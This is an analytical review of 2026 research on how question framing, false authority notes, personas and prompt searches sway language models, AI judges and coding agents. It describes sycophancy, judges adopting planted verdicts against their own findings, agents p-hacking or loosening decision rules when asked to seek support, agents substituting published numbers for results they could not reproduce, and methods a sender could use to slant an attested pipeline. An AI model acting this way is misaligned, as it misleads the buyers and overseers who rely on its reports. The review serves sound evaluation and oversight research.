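If an assertion biases the answer, rewriting it as a question might reduce the bias. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. Two language models then rated replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults.

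Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while matching assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the rating scale. Sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed in the assertion, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Having a separate model rewrite the assertion as a question before the main model saw it reduced sycophancy most. Having the main model do the rewriting was the next most effective method, and both worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

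That is good evidence about the tone of a reply on a topic with no settled answer, but weaker evidence about verdicts. A rewritten yes/no question still names an answer, and *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that for short factual answers, the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect and the user's stance for very little. FramingQA is consistent with this, since naming the right option raised accuracy even when the question cited evidence for a wrong one.

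Asking a question also gives little protection if the user states their belief just before it. In Parikh's larger test, stating the choice first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points over the plain question. Agreement rose by 48 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models that resisted "right?". These were personal decisions, in which a person's preference can be a good reason to agree, whereas an expert on heaters would have no reason to agree because of the user's preference.

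Researchers disagree about which form of assertion sways a model most. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, plain statements produced less sycophancy than expressions of belief or conviction. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that a plain statement had the strongest effect and that an appeal to authority also stood out from the rest. In that study, the kind of pressure mattered about twice as much as its wording. If that holds for the heater's pipeline, the company should use its private tries to test different kinds of cue instead of rewording one sentence.

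### Claims of authority

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compares two ways of suggesting the same wrong answer to a trivia question, "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" and "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". The table shows how many percentage points each sentence added to the rate of wrong answers for five of the eight models tested.

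| Model | "Verified source" | User who claims expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

In seven of the eight models, adding the sentence about a verified source changed 45–88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6% of its correct answers, though Kumar and Chopra's program could read only 77% of its replies. More authoritative wording generally had a larger effect. Experiments on the internal activity of three open models suggest that deference to sources is partly separate from deference to users, so training a model to defer less to users may not make it defer less to sources.

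In a fixed pipeline, a source cited in the question is only text that the company typed. Shapira and colleagues found that most models changed their answers nearly as often when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it. The model may therefore treat the company's sentence as though somebody had verified it.

When a model answers a trivia question, it has only its memory to check the claim against. The heater's pipeline has test reports, which should help. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied a case closer to the pipeline, in which AI agents judge whether another agent has completed a task and can run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding. The researchers added a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet, or found all of them met if the judge had originally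 failed the work. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still marked the work as failed. In 67% of the wrongly overturned verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those from Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then adopted the note's verdict. Both models adopted the note's verdict more often when they had taken more steps to investigate.

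To find out which features of such a note sway the judge, Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 mark which kinds of error appeared in failed work. A note asserting that an error was present swayed the judge far more than a note asking it to check for that error. The effect was largest when the claim came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier AI judge, and it grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text. In the pass/fail test, even a tentative doubt that followed "I only skimmed this" overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

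In the heater case, the company can't add notes to the system prompt, where the first set of notes went, because a fixed pipeline locks it. But the company can add a note at the end of the user's message, which was about as effective. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work, so a competitor who wanted a "no" might have an easier time than the company, which wants a "yes".

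The notes led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts, but also to overturn 18% of its correct ones. Across the judges, only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. In the rest, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. A careful expert would treat a colleague's warning as a reason to look again, and then decide based on what they found.

### Roles and identities

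On factual questions, what the question claims seems to affect the answer much more than who is asking. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, a user's claim to be an expert barely affected GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20, although it did sway some open models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varied the level of expertise users claimed, from novice upwards, and whether they introduced themselves in the first or third person. According to Kumar and Chopra's summary, stated expertise alone had little effect, and the first person had a stronger effect than the third.

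These experiments changed the identity of the person speaking but gave the model no expert role, so they don't show whether telling it "You are a safety engineer" would change a factual answer. That role adds no facts about the heater, so it should not change the pipeline's reading of a failure rate.

The supposed author's identity has clearer effects on how models evaluate a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 social and political statements. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different supposed authors. Average agreement was above 90% with no author named. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations. On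 international relations, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle. This fails the expert test, because the author's nationality has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. All four models are from an earlier generation, and the size of the effect varied too much between them for us to predict what a current model would do. Still, the results show that a sender can sometimes lower a rating by naming an unwelcome author, as well as raise it by naming a respected one.

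Models also tend to side with whoever tells the story. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts about personal conflicts from an online forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's view of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

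This suggests that "We make this heater and have worked hard on it. Is it safe?" is more likely to change the adjective the system uses than the failure rate it reports. But the buyer can rely on this difference only when the cue is about identity, since a false claim about a verified source moved purely factual answers by as much as 80 points.

### Which cues a buyer would notice

Some cues reveal that the company is steering the answer. "Write a report showing that the heater is safe, with citations" is plainly a request for one side of the case, and "I insist that it is safe" identifies the opinion as the company's. A buyer may also wonder why the company told the model to act as one of its engineers.

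Claims of authority had the largest effects on factual answers, but they are harder to recognize as a problem. "According to the verified test report, no unit overheated. Is the heater safe?" looks like helpful background, and it can persuade a buyer for much the same reason it sways the model. A buyer may not notice small cues such as "maybe?" or "we've settled on", and a "why" question can lead both the buyer and the model to assume its premise.

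People may also not rate a reply lower for being too agreeable. Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two AI models. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. A heater buyer has less reason to enjoy a reply that flatters the company, but can't tell from a signed "Yes" that the model was agreeing with somebody. Even a buyer who spots the cue can't tell how much it affected the answer without seeing the pipeline's output with that sentence removed.

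## Whether framing changes an AI agent's estimates or only its verdict

Suppose the independent body has also loaded five years of warranty records into the pipeline, and the company asks whether they show that the new heater overheats less often than the old one. The pipeline now has to work as an *agent*, which means it writes and runs its own code, decides which records to include and what counts as overheating, fits statistical models and writes a conclusion. A full set of such choices is a *specification*, and two reasonable specifications can give different results from the same records.

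The finished report contains an *estimate*, such as "0.3 percentage points less often", and a *verdict*, such as "the records support the claim". A careful buyer can ignore the verdict and read the estimate, but this gives no protection if the company's question changes the estimate too. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to this question, and their results seem to conflict.

### A new verdict on the same estimates

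In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already tackled with the same survey data. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had to write a plan before analysing anything, carry it out as written, avoid tuning the results, and finish by choosing "support", "lack of support" or "not testable".

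Each agent did this 20 times with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt added nothing to the task. The "belief" prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The "seek support" prompt told it to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs ended in "support".

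| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief had no clear effect. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, where negative numbers fit the hypothesis. The small changes in verdict could easily be due to chance. Human researchers' own views seemed to matter a little more. Teams that opposed immigration reported an average of −0.013, and neutral teams reported −0.001.

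Telling Claude Code to seek support reversed most of its verdicts. But the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. A buyer who saw every estimate, rather than only the word "support", would notice that about three quarters of them did not back the verdict.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as a split between a design layer, where the choice of measures, samples and models produces the estimates, and a verdict layer, where many estimates are reduced to one conclusion. They argue that variety is useful in the design layer because it shows how far the result depends on the method, but that the verdict layer needs a fixed rule. Without one, an agent that has run fifty models can choose its conclusion afterwards. People have this problem too. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive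 test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

The paper attributes Claude Code's new verdicts to its leaving out the rule for what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated such a rule, for instance that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant. Under the "seek support" prompt, only eight did. That drop is too small to explain 16 extra verdicts of "support". At least six of the eight "seek support" runs with a rule in the plan still reached "support", whereas none of the 11 neutral ones did. The conclusions differed more, with 10 of the neutral runs quoting their rule there and only two of the "seek support" runs doing so. The number of runs that wrote a rule and then left it out of the conclusion therefore rose from about one to six, while the number with no rule in the plan rose only from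 nine to 12. In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened the standard. In one of these, it saw the results and then adopted a rule that counted how many effects pointed in the right direction.

Codex's verdicts hardly changed, but its estimates may have. The share of estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's methods. That is an odd reading, since a sender looking for support would welcome fewer contrary results.

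### Holding a belief and looking for support

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, also found that estimates held steady until they reframed the request. They ran 640 sessions in which the agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda (2026) in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the estimates held even when the prompt asked outright for significant results, because the agents treated the request as scientific misconduct and refused. When the prompt instead presented a search through specifications as a legitimate way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and their estimates grew, most of all in the studies whose design left the most choices open.

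The agents' refusal therefore depended on whether the request looked like misconduct. This is a problem for a buyer who relies on seeing the question, because a request that looks like good practice to the agent may look that way to the buyer too.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) compared prompts that expressed a belief about the hypothesis with prompts that requested a particular result. They ran agents built on four models nearly 5,000 times on three problems, one of which was whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate so that the results would be comparable. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others asked the agent to find supporting specifications within conventional practice, or openly encouraged it to hunt for a significant result.

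Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. But runs supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the problem, when the prompt encouraged hunting for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. On two of the problems, the agents encouraged to hunt also reported lower (more statistically significant) p-values. On the third, about television news and political views, the p-values differed much less between prompts, but the support rate still differed by 34 points. That looks more like Claude Code's behaviour in the immigration study, where the verdict changed more than the statistics behind it.

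### One line in the question

Most of the effective prompts so far would look suspicious to a buyer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, changed the prompt much less. They knew the right answer because they had invented the data, which were prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. Prices at the merged hospitals rose in three of six departments, and by the end of the period the average rise across all six was 4.17%. A standard, correctly specified analysis that averaged over the whole period would give about 2%.

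Fourteen models were asked to analyse the data with code. The neutral question began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The slanted versions began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Most models answered each version 30 times.

The best models tended to give higher estimates when asked to show a rise, and gave lower ones when asked to show no rise. The reduction was large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate under the neutral question. Newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who knows more methods has more ways to reach a desired answer, and that a model good at reading context is also good at working out what the user hopes to hear. The pattern was similar when they relabelled the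 hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

This would be bad news for buyers who rely on the number, but the way the experiment measured estimates makes the result less clear. If a model concluded that there was no effect, its estimate was counted as zero. A model that calculated a 2% rise and then called it "no effect" would therefore appear to have changed its estimate when it had changed only its verdict. The measure of stability is also proportional, so a drop from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% change, but a drop from 20% to 19% counts as only 5%. This makes a model with small, accurate estimates look less stable than one with large, wrong ones. A separate score, which also gave marks for sound methods, fell most in the best models too, so the effect is probably not entirely an artefact. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the calculations.

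### Ten rounds with a belief

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) provides the best evidence that a belief can change the reported estimate. The researchers studied four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and one who wants looser laws. Twenty agents with each persona analysed the same data. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and each persona included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

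Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On immigration, agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0 percentage points in their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. The difference among 42 human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (calculated before rounding). The gap between the agents was about nine times the human one when measured by statistical significance. Opposing personas also produced different estimates on the other three questions.

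The two personas diverged even when there was no real effect to find. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any true link with attitudes to welfare, and the personas still differed by 0.8 points.

In the first round, the gap was close to zero on all four questions. It grew as the agents saw results and chose what to do next, and grew again when they picked their main finding. The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents with opposing personas found nearly the same negative effect in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted it, and planned a more elaborate model. The objection was reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent had no reason to raise it because it already had the result it expected.

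Pro-immigration agents also based their analyses on new arrivals more often than anti-immigration agents did, and on the number of immigrants already in a country less often. Analyses based on existing numbers usually gave negative results, while those based on new arrivals more often gave positive ones. Similarly, an agent that expected the new heater to be safer might keep looking for reasons to exclude overheating incidents, and each exclusion could be defensible by itself.

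### What reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues had a different AI model review the 160 final analyses for major errors, and 137 (86%) passed. Analyses from opposing personas passed at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed with at least two of the three. The reviewers often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

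These pass rates come from a fairly lenient test. Another AI agent had already repaired the faulty statistics it found. The reviewers then read a summary of the method, without seeing the other 99 models, and decided whether a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach. The result therefore shows that a slanted search can end in an analysis that looks sound to someone who, like the reader of a published report, doesn't see the rest of the search.

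The AI auditor that Bertran and colleagues used had much more information, because it read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 53% of runs when the prompt asked the agent to find support and 57% when it openly encouraged hunting, compared with 21–23% under the other prompts. Some of the difference from the 86% pass rate must come from the agents' behaviour, since these agents often overclaimed as well as searching, but the auditor could also see the search. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. In the heater example, a buyer with an attestation that covers only the final report would be in the same position as the reviewers who saw one method out of 100.

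### Why a belief mattered in one experiment and not in another

The immigration results seem to contradict each other. The experiments used the same survey programme and a similar belief, but the belief affected the reported estimates only in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate an agent produced, whereas Miao and colleagues looked mainly at the one it chose to report. An agent can report a more favourable result without changing its average much. The studies also made different comparisons. One compared prompts expressing two opposing beliefs, and the other compared a prompt expressing one belief with a neutral prompt. The gap should be wider between opposing beliefs. The heater company pushes in only one direction, so the comparison with a neutral prompt is closer to its case.

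The agents also worked differently. Those in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues had to commit to a plan before they saw any results, which left less room for a belief to influence what they tried next. The near-zero gap in the first of the ten rounds fits this explanation. But the ten-round prompt also began every round with "Recall your perspective on this research question", and the opposing personas included an instruction to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible. Either the repeated search or the repeated reminders could have widened the gap, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

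The choice of model is a less likely explanation for the different effects of a belief, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4. The gaps also remained similar when they fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate, so they did not depend on agents being free to redefine the question. But the model clearly matters for direct instructions, since the same request changed 16 of Claude Code's 20 verdicts and only two of Codex's.

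### Tasks with less freedom

If an agent slants its results by choosing among methods, it should have less room to slant them when the task fixes the method. A companion study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested something close to this. The agents received the data and code from 54 published papers and had to reproduce 221 specific results. For ten of these, some of the data or code was missing, and the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

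In some runs the agents also received the published paper. In others they received this paper and an instruction to try alternative approaches and select the results that best matched the paper. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Materials and instruction | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
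| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and the instruction | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Overall, the instruction did no harm. It helped Codex, whose rate of giving no answer fell from 12.2% of tasks with the paper alone to 0.5% with the instruction added. The agents had few choices to make, since they had existing code to run and one correct result to find.

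On the impossible tasks, by contrast, the agents sometimes reported numbers from the paper in place of results they couldn't produce. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the instruction, pointing out that Claude Code scored 70% with the paper and the instruction but 100% without the paper. But Claude Code scored slightly below 70% with the paper alone, so in its case the paper seems to have been the problem. Codex did get worse when the instruction was added. Each percentage comes from ten tasks run three times, so the differences are uncertain.

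The effect reported in the paper matters in the heater example because a question can supply a number. If the company writes "Our engineers measured a failure rate of 0.4%. What do the records show?" and the relevant records are missing, the pipeline may repeat the 0.4% instead of reporting the gap. The buyer would then see the company's own figure under an attested signature.

Balani and Panda gave their model no choice of methods. It received a finished summary of statistics and had only to explain what the summary showed, so the question could influence the interpretation but not the estimates. They collected 30 responses for each combination of four kinds of result and four instructions, 480 in total. Another language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each response misrepresented the result. The table gives the share that did.

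| Result in the summary | Neutral | "Be honest" | Look for support | Look for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 70% in the bottom row shows distortion in a third combination, although Balani and Panda write that two combinations account for nearly all of it. When told to look for faults, the model usually cast doubt on a real effect, for instance because the sample was small or the results looked too uniform.

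When the model was told to look for support in the study that was too small, its errors mostly went against the sender's interest. In most of those responses, it did not claim an effect but called the result a clean null, even though a study that small cannot rule out an effect. Only 5 of the 480 responses made a result look better than it was. The heater company would gain little from such a model, while a competitor who wanted to discredit a good test result could gain a lot, which fits what Brown and colleagues found with AI judges.

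The model never misrepresented the apparent effect that had another explanation. The summary helped considerably, because its statistics included a check, which the effect failed in every group of tasks. This suggests that a test report may be harder to slant when its limitations are stated plainly than when readers have to work them out.

All of these figures depend on the AI judge, whose labels are not entirely consistent. One label was meant for responses that changed only the tone and kept the correct conclusion, but in the two combinations with the most distortion, the judge applied it to 97–100% of responses and also marked nearly all of those as factually wrong. The instruction to look for faults also told the model to ignore anything positive, so a one-sided reply was partly a result of following the instruction. Balani and Panda do not name the model that wrote the responses, so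 it is hard to tell whether a current pipeline would behave the same way.

### What fits into the company's question

Miao and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt, which the sender can't change in a fixed pipeline. Their result therefore applies to the heater company only if the company can get the same effect through its question. The ten rounds, the reminders and the suggestions about what to vary were in the task prompt, which the sender writes. The company could include these in its question and add the persona, provided that the pipeline accepts long instructions and allows enough computing time. A run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

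None of these experiments tested the same persona in both places. Brown and colleagues' false notes worked about as well in either place, so moving the persona might not weaken it much. But the belief that Alizadeh and colleagues wrote into their prompt had no clear effect on agents that had to plan first. A persona may therefore have less effect when the operator's standing instructions require a plan, unless the question can override that requirement.

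The company can state its goal instead of using a persona. A customer might ordinarily type "I want to show that the new heater overheats less often," and in the hospital experiment a similar sentence was enough to change what the best models reported. A buyer who can read the question will at least see which answer the company wanted. A request to explore alternative analyses doesn't reveal this, so the buyer would need to know how many analyses the agent ran and how it chose among them.

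## What a sender gains by trying many questions and reporting one

Unreported attempts matter even when the pipeline only answers yes or no. Suppose the heater company privately asks it ten neutral-looking questions, such as "Is the heater safe?" and "Would you call this heater safe to use?", and publishes a signed "safe" if any of them gets one. How much this helps the company depends on how often each wording gets a wrong answer and whether the different wordings get wrong answers about the same heaters.

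### How quickly extra tries add up

Suppose a safe heater always gets the answer "safe", and each wording of the question wrongly produces "safe" for an unsafe heater 10% of the time. A buyer who starts 30% confident that the heater is safe and sees "safe" in answer to a single question should end up 81% confident, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81.

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* wordings wrongly produces "safe" is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten wordings and 88% for twenty. A buyer who knows that the company always tries ten wordings and publishes the best answer should be only 40% confident that the heater is safe, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.40. Buyers who approve a heater when they are at least 50% confident could accept the best of five wordings but not the best of six. If buyers wrongly assume that the company asked once, it can try twenty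 wordings and get approval for all safe heaters and 88% of unsafe ones.

Suppose instead that every wording gives the wrong answer for the same tenth of unsafe heaters, perhaps because their test reports contain the same misleading figure. The sender then gains nothing by trying more wordings, and the buyer can stay 81% confident. Real pipelines lie between these cases. The table adds two invented examples, and in every row a single wording gives the wrong answer for about 10% of unsafe heaters.

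| Which unsafe heaters fool the pipeline | Two random wordings disagree | Wrong "safe" within 10 tries | Within 20 tries | Buyer's justified confidence, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any heater, independently for each wording | 18% | 65% | 88% | 40% |
| 5% fool every wording, and the rest fool one wording in 19 | 9.5% | 45% | 68% | 49% |
| 20% are close calls that fool half the wordings, and the rest fool none | 10% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
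| The same 10% fool every wording | 0% | 10% | 10% | 81% |

Comparing pairs of wordings would hardly distinguish the two middle rows, whose disagreement rates are 9.5% and 10%. But twenty tries produce a wrong "safe" for 68% of unsafe heaters in one row and 20% in the other. A company that can try many wordings gains much more from rare errors spread across all heaters than from frequent errors on a few.

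The company can get a signed "safe" only for unsafe heaters where at least one acceptable wording produces that answer. If these make up less than about 43% of unsafe heaters, buyers can still approve a heater on a signed "safe", even if they assume the company tried every acceptable wording.

### Searching through models and prompts

In their work on LLM hacking, Baumann and colleagues measure something close to that share for statistical tests on texts that a model has labelled. The heater's pipeline would do similar work if it labelled warranty complaints as "overheating" or "something else" and compared the new heater with the old one.

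Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing, and one hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researchers ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels, and compared each statistical result with the result from human labels.

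They measure risk for a reasonable set-up picked at random, which corresponds to a single try, and feasibility for the most favourable set-up, which corresponds to an unlimited search. The table compares GPT-4o's average over its prompts with the best that a dishonest researcher could do by choosing both a model and a prompt.

| Error wanted | GPT-4o, average prompt | Best choice among the seven strongest models | Best choice among all 18 models |
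|---|---|---|---|
| Find an effect where there is none | 26.3% | 69.7% | 94.4% |
| Hide a true effect | 31.7% | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| Reverse a true effect | 4.3% | 19.9% | 68.3% |

The 94.4% figure includes significant effects in either direction, but a sender usually wants one in particular. A false effect in the positive direction was feasible for 71.2% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and one in the negative direction for 82.5%, so for about 59% of them a researcher could have "proved" either of two opposite claims. With only the seven strongest models, the first two rates fall to 38.3% and 42.5%, and the share with both directions feasible falls to about 11%.

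Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treated a hypothesis as having no effect if the human labels gave a result that wasn't significant at the 5% level, so a model whose labels gave a barely significant result counted as a false positive. They later found that the effect estimated from the model's labels differed significantly from the one based on human labels in only about half of the false positives. A sender who only needs to call a result "significant" can still exploit the false positives where the two estimates don't differ significantly.

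### What prompts alone can do

The heater company cannot switch models, so these figures overstate its control. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same job tasks with the same rubric, and the average score differed by a factor of 3.6. In one analysis that used the scores, the estimated effect was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's.

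Baumann and colleagues claim that "with just a handful of prompt paraphrases" almost anything can be made to look significant. But they do not report how often changing the prompt alone would produce a false positive on one fixed model. Their closest result is from a stricter test that required two prompts on the same model to produce the false positive. This was possible for 88.6% of hypotheses with no true effect, or 59.0% with the strongest models, but the researcher could still choose the model.

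Their figures do set limits for GPT-4o. A researcher who could change only its prompt could have produced a false positive for between 26% and 70% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and reversed between 4% and 20% of the true effects. The lower limits are the average prompt's success rates, which at least one prompt must match or exceed. The upper limits are the rates for a group of seven models that includes GPT-4o, since one model cannot offer more choice than the group. They apply to only five to seven prompts per task, and a sender could try hundreds.

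In their study of p-hacking, Thomas and colleagues ran 11 set-ups on each of 20 models and reported the results for each model separately. One model gave no usable answers. In one task, the models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so none should be labelled as AI-written. The researchers counted a set-up as successfully hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

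Only 23 of the 197 valid combinations of model and set-up (12%) reached that bar, but 12 of the 19 models reached it with at least one set-up. Some set-ups changed the sampling settings, which a fixed pipeline locks, but all 12 models could also be hacked just by changing the prompt or asking for ten reviews to be labelled at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI when given them one at a time, whatever the prompt, and 13% when given them in batches of ten. A buyer who read the question probably wouldn't object to batches.

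None of the five newest models, released in April and May 2026, reached the threshold. This is encouraging, but a determined sender could try many more than 11 set-ups.

A sender could shift the answers much less on the other task, in which models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The right answer was the second day about half the time, and a set-up counted as hacked if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so a result that just meets this threshold is hard to distinguish from luck. Only two of 184 results reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance. Most of the evidence that newer models remain hackable comes from the 53% threshold. Four of the six newest models count as hackable when both tasks are included, but only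 one does on the peer reviews alone.

The difference between the tasks probably comes from the direction of the errors. When a model misjudges food diaries, it can err towards either day and the errors largely cancel, but when it misjudges a human-written review, it can err only towards "AI". Judging an unsafe heater is more like judging the reviews, because every wrong verdict favours the company.

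### Why a small average effect leaves room for a large search

In Baumann and colleagues' regression, features of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in wrong conclusions. This is compatible with the high feasibility rates, because prompts with the same error rate can fail on different hypotheses. Suppose five prompts each produce a false positive on a different fifth of the hypotheses. All five have an error rate of 20%, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance in errors. Yet a researcher who picks the prompt after seeing the results can get a false positive on every hypothesis.

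The figure of less than 1% covers only whether the prompt included worked examples and whether it was long or short. It does not measure the effect of one paraphrase compared with another. The whole regression explained only 15% of the variance, and any effect of a particular wording on a particular hypothesis would mostly fall in the other 85%. The regression also counted label accuracy separately, and accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between a model's best and worst prompts.

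Choices can also matter mainly in combination. Miao and colleagues sorted the 4,392 immigration analyses their agents had run by the size of the estimated effect, and found that no single choice of method fully separated the positive results from the negative ones. The sign depended on several choices together, so a test that varied one choice at a time could miss results that a search would find.

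Some kinds of paraphrase help a sender more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one labelling prompt in several ways that kept its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by about 3 points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. The heater company would therefore do better to restructure its sentence than to replace "safe" with "not dangerous".

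### Mapping every reasonable prompt

Researchers can show how much a result depends on their choices by running many defensible combinations of those choices and sorting the results from lowest to highest. The sorted results form a specification curve, and a sender who can search freely can report a result near one end of it.

*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, ICML 2026) applied this method to language models that stand in for survey respondents. It mapped 2,592 combinations of choices such as model, persona, question framing, temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and number of worked examples. It used three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and looked at the gap between simulated supporters of the two parties.

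The gap went in the expected direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and in 83% for the third. Its size was less reliable, because the simulated gap was about twice the real one on the well-posed questions. On gun control, framing accounted for 16% of the variance in responses and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model accounted for the most variance.

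This is fairly good news for anyone who reports a typical specification, but less so for a buyer facing a sender who can search. If 5% of specifications give the wrong direction, there is a 64% chance that twenty picked at random will include at least one that does. If 17% do, the chance is 98%. A fixed pipeline would stop the sender from choosing the model and temperature, which would remove an unknown share of the wrong results. But the sender could still choose the framing, the choice that mattered most on a topic like gun control.

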